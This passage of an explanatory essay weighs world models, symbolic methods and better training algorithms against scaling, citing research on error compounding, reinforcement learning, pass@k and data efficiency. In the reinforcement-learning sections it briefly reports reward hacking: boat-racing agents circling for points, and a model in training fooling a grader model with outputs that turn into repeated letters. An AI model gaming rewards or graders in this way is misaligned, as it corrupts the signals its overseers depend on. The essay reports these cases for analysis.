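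This design is meant to let the system ignore what it can't predict. When a car drives past a tree, a model can predict the car's path but not the flutter of each leaf. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves, but a JEPA encoder can leave them out. Language models avoid much of this problem because text already omits most such detail, and because they can give a probability for each of a limited set of tokens. LeCun doubts that their success will carry over to the physical world, however much text developers use. He wants to train on video, images, audio and scientific measurements instead.

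Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, also argue that a learner has to separate cause from correlation to predict the result of an action. A learner that only reads records of the world learns which things go together. Wet streets go with open umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas does not make the streets wet. They concede that a world model trained only by watching has the same weakness, so the argument applies mostly to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a language model takes actions and learns from the results, although today mainly in software.

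LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to build world models of this kind. According to Transformer, the company has no plans yet to make money. In the Brown lecture, LeCun called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He was also modest about his own approach, saying that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path.

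Other companies use "world model" to mean something different. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes as pixels, which JEPA is designed to avoid, and AI agents can explore those scenes for only a few minutes. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need far more data to improve, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, so startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. World models may therefore replace one part of the current approach but still depend on scale as much as language models do.

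### Do errors build up?

LeCun has also argued for years that generating text one token at a time is bound to fail over long stretches. Suppose each token has a probability e of leading the answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

P(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 1% and n = 1,000, this is about 0.004%. Alaswad and colleagues repeat the argument and conclude that a world model is more stable because it uses feedback to update its picture of the situation.

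The formula assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. None of these assumptions holds well. Most tokens, such as the end of a long word, are nearly certain. If a 1,000-token answer contains only 20 real decisions, each with a 1% risk, it stays correct 82% of the time. Errors also cluster in the problems that a model hasn't learned to solve. If e is zero on half of all problems and 2% on the other half, the average is still 1%, but the model gets about half of its 1,000-token answers right.

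Recovery changes the result most. Let r be the chance, at each token, that a model that has gone wrong gets back on course. The chance of being on course after n tokens becomes

P(n) = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

If r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. But with e = 1% and r = 10%, the probability levels off at 91%, however long the text becomes. Models that write out their reasoning do go back and correct themselves, and agents that run programs see error messages.

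The lengths that models now handle are also evidence against the formula. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on attempts of up to 48,000 tokens. A model that could never recover from an error would have to make less than one in 69,000 tokens to succeed on half of its attempts at that length. So either errors are extremely rare or models can recover from them, and in both cases long answers can still succeed. LeCun's argument still applies where r is close to zero, as when an agent makes a wrong assumption early in a project and nothing later reveals it.

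A world model has the same problem if it feeds its own predictions back into itself. The robot in LeCun's design avoids this by looking at the real cup after every movement. A language model does much the same when it runs a test after every change to a program.

Alaswad and colleagues tried to compare the two approaches directly with FLUX, a game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. Agents trained by reinforcement learning won about 79% of their games, compared with 11% for language models, which made illegal moves and lost track of the position. But the contest was uneven, because the researchers had turned the rules into a simulator and trained the winning agents inside it. Those agents always had an exact description of the position, while the language models had only the text. The experiment shows the value of keeping an exact record of the game, which a language model with access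 to a computer could also do by writing a program.

### Symbols and new concepts

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack variables, the placeholders that let a rule apply to anything. In one of his early examples, a network learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which end in 0. When tested on odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong because the connections for that digit had never been trained to produce a 1. A person sees the rule, output = input, and applies it to every number. On this view, more data only covers more cases, and a network without explicit rules will keep failing on cases that differ from its training in some important way. Marcus therefore wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with programs that handle symbols, rules and stored facts.

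Symbolic AI has a poor record on its own. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors about bacterial infections and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The resulting program left out everything the doctors knew but could not put into words, as Transformer notes. Today's networks are also better at using variables than the ones Marcus first criticised. The attention mechanism in a transformer can copy any word from one place to another, so a model can use a name it has never seen before.

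Language models can also write and run programs, which gives them real variables and exact rules. In that sense, developers have already built neurosymbolic systems. Marcus can fairly count this as support for his view, but it supports only the mild form of the missing-component claim, because developers added the symbolic part without changing the network. The stronger form would need evidence that symbols have to be inside the model. Such evidence might be a kind of problem that models with tools still fail to solve as they grow, but that a system with built-in symbols can solve.

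According to Transformer, Cao thinks the human mind works by constantly updating a graph of concepts. People can change both the concepts and the links between them, which may be how they arrived at new ideas like number and entropy. A trained language model has fixed weights, so Cao argues that it can only recombine what it has stored. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to combine language models with a symbolic procedure that can revise its concepts.

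The argument that a model with fixed weights can only have fixed ideas is weak. A computer's processor doesn't change when it runs a new program, because the new part is in memory. Similarly, a language model can define and name a concept in its chain of thought, then use it in the rest of its reasoning. Recombining familiar elements can also produce substantial new results. Every mathematical proof is a new arrangement of familiar symbols, and models have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Cao could reply that proving a conjecture is different from inventing a concept like entropy. But if fixed weights are the obstacle, a method for updating them would remove it, with or without symbols.

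His company's best-known example is also inconclusive. An engineer asked its system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor each gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, which produced files for something similar. The files looked passable to two people with no training in the field. Scientists had published work on such lattices for decades, so both systems may have drawn on known ideas. A fair test would use a concept that appears nowhere in the training data, which is very hard to check.

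### World models that arise from prediction

LeCun's case would be much weaker if training on prediction produced a world model anyway, and a 2022 experiment with the game Othello shows that it can. A small transformer trained on about 20 million randomly generated games came to represent the board, which it was never shown. It predicted legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. A second, much simpler network could identify the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity, and was wrong less than 2% of the time.

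To test whether the transformer used this internal board, the researchers altered its activity as if a disc had changed colour. It then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence against the claim that a next-token predictor can only learn which words go together. But Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and the model was trained on far more games than any person could play.

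The New York study shows how such a model can fail. A transformer trained on the shortest routes for taxi trips gave valid directions about 99% of the time. When the researchers forced it to take random detours, with a 1% chance of one at each turn, its success rate fell to about two-thirds.

Another transformer, trained on random walks through the city, handled detours far better. Both had the same kind of architecture and training objective, so the difference came from the data. A model trained only on the best routes gets no examples of what happens after a wrong turn. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that good prediction guarantees a good world model. It supports LeCun's view that learning from varied actions is valuable, but gives little reason to think that a transformer can't learn this way.

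Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose you want to know how likely a lever is to open a door. You let the agent choose between having the door open at most k times in n pulls and having it open more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so you can estimate the probability by changing k and seeing where the agent's choice switches. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so you can extract a more accurate model from agents that can handle longer goals.

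The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and that the environment's rules stay the same. It does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Within those limits, it supports LeCun's claim that general agents need world models but undermines the claim that they need a special module for one. Any language model that becomes a general agent will have a world model in its weights. The theorem does not show whether scaling will turn a language model into a general agent.

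### Predicting the results of actions

More recent work tests language models on the task in LeCun's definition, predicting what an action will do. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used environments where actions and results are both text. They gave models the history of an episode and the next action, and asked them to predict the result. They tested general-purpose models with three worked examples, and trained two small open models on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded episodes per environment.

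A world model also has to stay accurate over many steps. To measure this, the team had AI agents complete tasks in the small model's simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the success rate of agents that acted in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulation worked as well as those chosen in the real environment.

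| Environment | Best general-purpose model: correct next state | Trained 7-billion-parameter model: correct next state | Consistency ratio of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

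The TextWorld row also tests the compounding-error argument. The model's predictions were right 70.6% of the time, yet its plans worked nearly as well as those made in the real game. If every wrong prediction ruined a plan, only 3% of ten-step plans would work. Part of the reason for the difference is that the scoring required an exact match, so a harmless change in wording counted as an error. Many tokens in ordinary text can also be changed without harm.

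In WebShop the model did drift, mainly because it could not predict what a search would return. When Li and colleagues started episodes with real search results, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model also helped agents check purchases, which can't be undone in WebShop. Agents simulated the checkout first and went ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. The stronger agents gained less, perhaps because they already anticipated most of what would happen.

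These results weaken LeCun's claim that the architecture is at fault, because an ordinary language model learned to predict the effects of actions very well in simple environments. They also show that standard training had not fully taught this skill, because the best general-purpose models of 2025 trailed a small model trained to make these predictions. That gap fits the weak-training view better than any version of the missing-component view.

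*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026) extended the idea to the computer work that agents do. The team trained language models to predict what the computer would show next, using more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven areas, including software engineering, web search, command lines and Android phones. To test the models, the team collected 2,170 real interactions and had another AI model score each prediction against what had happened.

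The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 for the same model without this training. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that had no such training as far as the team knew, scored 58.3, so it was about as good at this task as a model built for it. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that almost no agents can predict the outcome of their actions. But no model came close to a perfect score, and on web search, where the answer depends on the changing contents of the internet, the best score was only 37.8.

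Training a model in one area also helped it in others. In one experiment, a model received reinforcement learning only on predicting what a command line would show. Its score on that task rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores for software engineering and web search each rose by more than 11 points. This suggests that the model had learned something general about how computers respond to actions, such as how one error leads to the next.

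The simulated computers were also useful for training agents. Agents that practised web search inside the model, with obstacles the team had designed to expose their weaknesses, scored 50.3% on a search test, compared with 45.6% for agents that practised with a live search engine. The simulation worked well only when the team gave it a detailed description of the starting state. This result helps the scaling view, since a language model can supply some of the practice that developers are short of. It does little to answer Byrnes's objection that each new skill still takes a large training project, because training these agents was also a large project.

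None of these tests involved sight or touch. Even the phone screens were given to the model as text descriptions of buttons and menus. LeCun's claim about the physical world is therefore still open. The visual mistakes that leading models made on Humanity's First Exam, a 2026 test of questions that people find easy, provide some support for it.

### Learning from video

The best evidence for LeCun's own method comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, while he still worked there. Meta first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having it predict representations of the hidden parts. Meta then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to learn how the arm's movements change the scene.

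The team gave the system a picture of the desired result. The system predicted the results of many possible series of movements, chose the series whose predicted result was closest to the picture, made the first movement and then planned again. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories that it had no data from. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar cup or box and put it somewhere else.

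This supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn a good deal by watching and then need little practice to act. Sixty-two hours is not much more than the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of learners. But the system first watched the equivalent of 114 years of video, and the tasks were short. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and for picking up and placing an object, the team had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the goal. V-JEPA 2 lacks the hierarchy that LeCun's design uses to break a goal into steps.

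V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers. Meta trained it with gradient descent on GPUs, and it improved with more data and larger networks. It differs from a language model mainly in what it predicts and what data it learns from. If this approach succeeds, LeCun will have been right that predicting text is not enough, but the missing component may be a new training objective for transformers.

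## The case that the training algorithms are weak

A new training objective changes how a network learns and doesn't require a new architecture. Supporters of the weak-training view think current AI systems are limited mainly by how they learn. The best known are Rich Sutton, David Silver, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. They agree that today's models learn too little from their experience, but they disagree about the remedy and have nearly opposite opinions of reinforcement learning.

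### A world too big to learn in advance

In July 2026 Sutton left games programmer John Carmack's AI company to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's goal as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia, the two founders start from what they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds. Two of the largest AI systems could never fully model each other, since each is as complex as the other. Every agent therefore has to rely on a rough approximation of the world. The best approximation depends on the part of the world the agent ends up in, so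 it has to keep learning after it gets there.

Sutton calls synthetic data, which developers generate with programs or other models, "a big mistake" because any program people can write describes a world smaller than the real one. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. An expert would have to work out what good training data looks like before developers could generate it, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need the expert. The interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers must have repeatedly found and fixed errors in the simulator. He wants the agent to build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

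Sutton objects that a language model's weights never change in use, though he accepts starting with human knowledge. Javed says that updating the weights after each new example, the obvious fix, damages what the model already knows. The coding tool Cursor avoids this by updating its model on large batches of data from many users, but then no single user can teach the model anything specific. Sutton would give every weight its own step size, which sets how far one example can move it, and have the network learn these step sizes too. Most weights would then barely move. He would also keep adding new random units to the network. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch this way, because the model has to learn how to learn along with everything else.

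The big world hypothesis is a good reason to want agents that learn on the job, but it is weaker evidence against current algorithms, because an agent can also adapt through its context window or its notes. Sutton allowed for this in a 2025 essay with Silver, where they counted adaptation in context as a form of reinforcement learning. The new methods are also unproven at scale. Sutton told Sequoia that he and Javed have a vision and "inklings" of how to carry out each step.

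### Learning without human data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that agents will soon learn mostly from data they generate by acting, because developers are using up the human data that can still improve a strong model. Its main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

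Silver and Sutton also want different rewards. An expert who grades cake recipes without tasting the cakes will mark down one that sounds odd, so a model trained on those grades can never discover that the cake tastes good. A "grounded" reward would come from people who had eaten the cake. A language tutor could similarly learn from its students' exam results, and a health assistant from its user's sleep and heart rate. A separate network would choose and combine such signals to suit each user's goal, and would adjust when the user was unhappy with the result.

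Measured results can mislead a learner too. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents learning to play a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. An agent could exploit profit, sales or "likes", all on Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards, in a similar way. User feedback would help only if users noticed the trick.

Silver has since gone further than the essay with his company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a system that would discover everything through its own actions, with no pretraining or imitation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. It has published no paper, demonstration or benchmark result, according to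 the research firm FutureSearch, whose median forecast for the first one is November 2027.

The closest precedent is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go without studying human games. But it had the exact rules and a clear result in every game. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind never moved from simulators to open-ended problems. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that several of Ineffable's cofounders worked on, first learned to imitate human players. Ineffable also seems to be relying on simulation. It has advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", but Sutton says any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world.

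Patel, who has interviewed Sutton, thinks the contrast between imitation and experience is exaggerated. In remarks collected by StationLM, he describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long. He compares human data to fossil fuel, which will run out but was a sensible way to start an industrial civilisation. AlphaProof's training supports his view, since it started with human proofs and then improved using its own.

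### Practice that does not carry over

Sutskever, who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that the most basic problem with models is that they generalise far worse than people. He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

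This could explain why models did so well on tests and yet, in his experience, could introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. Companies have teams that build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspects these teams get ideas from the tests they want to score well on. Building tasks this way would do little harm if the skills models learned carried over well to other work.

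His goal is a system that, like a bright 15-year-old, knows little but can learn any job. He says he has ideas about the missing learning principle but can't discuss them, so nobody outside his company can assess them, and he offers no measurements. The published evidence on transfer is mixed. Training on mathematics has helped one model and hurt another on unrelated tasks, while Alibaba's Qwen team found that training a model to predict a command line improved its predictions in other areas. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice.

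Karpathy has the lowest opinion of the method itself. In October 2025 he told Patel that reinforcement learning is "terrible", but that everything before it was much worse. He does not think people learn to solve problems through reinforcement learning. He also distrusts the comparisons with animals that Sutton likes. In *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), he points out that a zebra can walk soon after birth, so evolution must have put much of that skill into its DNA.

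The four therefore want very different amounts of change. Silver would give up human data, while Karpathy credits pretraining with greatly improving how models represent the world. Sutton would retrain everything with a method that does not rely on gradients alone. Karpathy expects AI to remain a giant neural network trained by gradient descent, and thinks it needs perhaps three to five more major updates to the training algorithms. If he is right, supporters of the scaling view could reasonably call those updates ordinary improvements.

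### Which step deserves the credit?

Karpathy's complaint is about credit assignment, which means working out which earlier steps deserve credit or blame for a result. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score. For the model that succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts, this is 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the algorithm assigns this one number to all 10,000 tokens. It then makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

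Leaving out some refinements, the change in the weights w is

Δw ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | earlier tokens),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, xᵢ,ₜ is its token number t, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more probable. Aᵢ has no t in it, so all 10,000 tokens get the same credit. Suppose a successful attempt spends 6,000 tokens on a method that leads nowhere before the model tries another. The algorithm reinforces the dead end as much as the idea that solved the problem. If another attempt is sound until a slip in the last line, the algorithm discourages all of it. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw".

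The method still works because the errors average out. A useful step turns up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over many attempts training strengthens it more than it weakens it. But this averaging takes many attempts. Suppose attempts succeed 30% of the time when they include a certain step and 20% when they don't. It takes about 150 attempts of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. If the step adds only one percentage point to the success rate, it takes about 15,000 of each.

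A person would look back over the work and decide which parts went well. Developers have tried to imitate this by having another language model grade each step. Karpathy says this works for a while, until the model in training produces an output that fools the grader. In one case he describes, the scores suddenly became perfect because the grader gave full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into repeated letters. Developers can train the grader to reject those letters, but a network with billions of parameters has many such weaknesses.

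Another remedy is a value function, which estimates during the work how likely it is to succeed. This is the critic in Byrnes's design. If V is the estimate, the credit for a step that earns no immediate reward is simply

δ = V(after the step) − V(before the step).

If the estimate falls from 40% to 10% when a line of reasoning fails, δ is −0.3, and the algorithm can discourage that line of reasoning without waiting for the final answer. Sutton helped develop this method, called temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it was hard to make such estimates for long chains of thought, partly because a model may be on the wrong track and later recover. Sutskever replied that deep learning could surely manage it. But he thinks developers could get the same reinforcement learning results without value functions, only more slowly.

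Despite these faults, reinforcement learning has been very productive. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* attributes this success to better pretrained models and more stable training, and lists credit assignment over long tasks among the open problems. In an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy acknowledges that models have made "dramatic strides" at programming. He says this is because a program can check the results, while writing is much harder to judge.

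### How much a pass or fail can teach

The straw can be measured. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether one attempt passed or failed gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. At 1%, about four-fifths of the information comes from the rare successes. Each of those is worth 6.6 bits, and each failure only 0.015. A group of 16 attempts will contain no success 85% of the time, and then every attempt equals the average and the algorithm described above learns nothing.

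H(p) doesn't depend on the length of the attempt, so a longer attempt can provide less information per token. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated the effect in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens, which Ord considered realistic for tasks that take a person an hour or two, yields a hundredth of that. In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information per token as the shorter attempts and 3 million times as much as the longer ones.

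But much of those 3 bits is noise. In Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, a model of Chinchilla's size has a loss of 1.94, or 2.8 bits per token. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 2.4 bits, so only about 0.35 bits are left to learn. This reduces Ord's first ratio from 30,000 to about 3,500, which is still large. Ten million pass-or-fail results contain at most 1.25 megabytes of information, less than many digital photographs.

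The low information rate matters less when the information is useful. Ord points out that it is nearly always useful to know whether a task succeeded, whereas much of the text on the internet is of little use to anyone. Choosing among things a model can already do also takes little information. Picking the best of 1,024 known strategies takes 10 bits, while building a strategy from nothing could take millions. The low rate is therefore a serious problem for Silver's plan to start without pretraining, but a much smaller one for a model that already knows a great deal.

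Better algorithms can also get more out of each attempt. AlphaZero learned from the results of games, which carry at most 1.6 bits each (a win, a draw or a loss), but it also searched ahead at every move and trained its network to match the move probabilities the search produced. Language models can get more detailed feedback through on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own solution and a larger, stronger teacher model provides the probabilities it would have assigned at every token. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared this with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

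That is a big saving, but somebody has to train the teacher first, so distillation does not directly improve the strongest model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) lets a model act as its own teacher. When an attempt at a program fails, the model reads the error message and predicts each token of the attempt again. Training then moves its original predictions towards the new ones. Ordinary pass-or-fail training ignores the error message, which can contain far more than one bit of information. On hard problems, the method found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

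### Does reinforcement learning teach or only sharpen?

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, it may mostly select among abilities that pretraining provided. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. They usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

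where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared pretrained models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learned models did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the pretrained models caught up and then solved more problems. The pattern held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made the models find good solutions more reliably but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, widened that range.

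For example, suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

When k is large, models can also succeed by lucky guessing. In the American AIME competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would solve a given problem 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions and found valid reasoning among them. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that standard, the trained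 models stayed ahead of the base models at every k tested.

Other researchers thought the training had been too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed on every attempt, including BoxNet, a task absent from its training. It gained most where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, its pass@k fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The Qwen3 comparison is inconclusive. With 64 attempts, reinforcement learning left the mathematics score at 90.0% and distillation raised it to 93.3%, a difference of one question on a 30-question exam.

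The distinction between teaching and sharpening is also less clear on long tasks. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually write any proof. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is one in 10²⁰, which in practice means never. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the chance of completing the proof becomes 12%. The trained model can then write a proof that the original in practice could not, even though the original could already produce each step some of the time. This makes the 2026 proofs of open conjectures easier to understand, since a proof can be new as a whole without requiring any step that the pretrained model could never have produced.

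Ord's worry about breadth remains. He expects reinforcement learning to greatly improve models in the areas developers train on, but much less elsewhere. Pretraining, by contrast, improved thousands of skills that developers had not targeted, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. Ord's precedent is DeepMind's early agents, one of which was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses.

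### How much data people and models need

Children learn to talk from far less language than models use. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly a trillion words, or 10,000 times what the child hears. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which a child would need well over a million years to hear.

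A model learns much more than a child does, including dozens of languages, the law of many countries and how to program. It learns all this from text, while a child also sees, touches and asks questions. Sight can't explain most of the difference in language learning, because blind children learn to talk too. Sutskever thinks a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but has a deeper understanding of what they know, and avoids mistakes that models make.

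Evolution could also explain why people learn quickly. Animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and Sutskever accepts that this probably helps people a great deal with both. Children who learn to drive at 16, for example, already have excellent vision. But he thinks evolution can't explain how people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved to do them. If people learn those quickly too, in his view, they must have a better learning algorithm than current AI systems do.

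The size of the genome supports part of this. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. It could still specify a good learning algorithm, useful rewards and a layout that makes some things easy to learn. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that people may be better than AI only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. Mathematics may be less of an exception than Sutskever thinks, because people invented its notation and teaching methods to suit human minds. A fairer comparison would use a task that suits neither people nor AI, such as predicting how proteins fold.

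Sutskever also raises the possibility that neurons do more computation than researchers think, which would count against his view. If they do, the brain may be able to learn from little data partly because it applies so much computation to that data, and machines could do the same.

Experiments with a fixed amount of text suggest that better training methods can, to some extent, learn more from the same data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, not much more than a child hears, with no limit on computation. Using larger models and repeating the text more often eventually made the results worse, because the models began to memorise the text. Kim and colleagues prevented this with about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. They then trained several models separately and averaged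 their predictions. In the limit of unlimited computation, the combined method needed 5.17 times less data than their baseline to reach the same loss. Distilling the group into one smaller model kept most of the benefit.

In 2026, Q Labs, a small research group, reported a tenfold gain in its *NanoGPT Slowrun* project, which used 100 million tokens and a similar combination of large networks, strong penalties and averaging. Results from the BabyLM competition support the same conclusion. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by giving the model simple text first, which mostly failed. The winners of the first competition, in 2023, used an improved transformer design, and in 2024 the organisers found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher.

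A tenfold gain closes only a quarter of a 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. It also came from familiar methods and a lot of extra computation, as a supporter of the scaling view would predict. Closing the rest of the gap may require a new learning principle, but nobody has published one that does so.

### Telling a weak algorithm from too little experience

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, told Patel in September 2026 that much depends on how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. In the scaling formula, the loss due to limited data is B/D^β. An algorithm that makes every token worth k tokens changes this to B/(kD)^β, so developers could get the same benefit from k times as much data. In that case the amount of data was the limit, and the algorithm only reduced how much was needed. Kim and colleagues' results appear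 to fit this case, since they project that their gain will stay roughly constant as the amount of data grows. If a new algorithm instead raised β, its advantage would keep growing with more data. If it lowered the loss at which progress stops, no amount of data would let the old algorithm catch up.

In one small reinforcement learning case, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling on the success rate by computing the model's final layer more precisely. More training with the old settings would not have reached the new ceiling. For general agency, the test should be a job that did not exist when the model was trained, such as running an unfamiliar business in new software. Two copies of the same pretrained model would each get 50 hours to learn the job, one with current methods and one with the new algorithm. The first copy would then continue for 5,000 hours. If it levelled off below what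 the second had reached in 50, the algorithm would be the limit. If it caught up, experience would be the limit, although the extra training might take too long for a company that needed a manager within a week.

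## How much past progress came from scale, algorithms and data

Chips, training algorithms and data have all improved over the past decade, and the three views depend partly on how much each improvement contributed to progress. But some algorithms help only in large models, so nobody can fully separate their contribution from that of the chips.

Researchers compare algorithms with computation using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which computation would have had to grow to bring the same benefit as an improvement. If an old method takes 3 × 10²² operations to reach a certain loss and a new method takes 10²², the new method's gain is threefold. A developer who adopts the new method and also uses four times as much computation will get a model as good as the old method could have produced with 12 times as much. Because the factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. Here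 the algorithm's share of the improvement is log 3 / log 12, or 44%.

Researchers can't observe the quality of an algorithm directly, so they usually take the total rise in capability, subtract what the growth in computation would explain, and call the rest algorithmic progress. That remainder also includes any other improvements, such as better training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists estimate technological progress, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

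### Estimates from published models

In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI used the results of hundreds of language models to estimate how much algorithmic progress had improved training efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's estimate as a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling roughly every eight months. That gain is 4.3 orders of magnitude. Training computation grew by about seven, so algorithms would account for 38% of the combined growth of 11.3 orders of magnitude.

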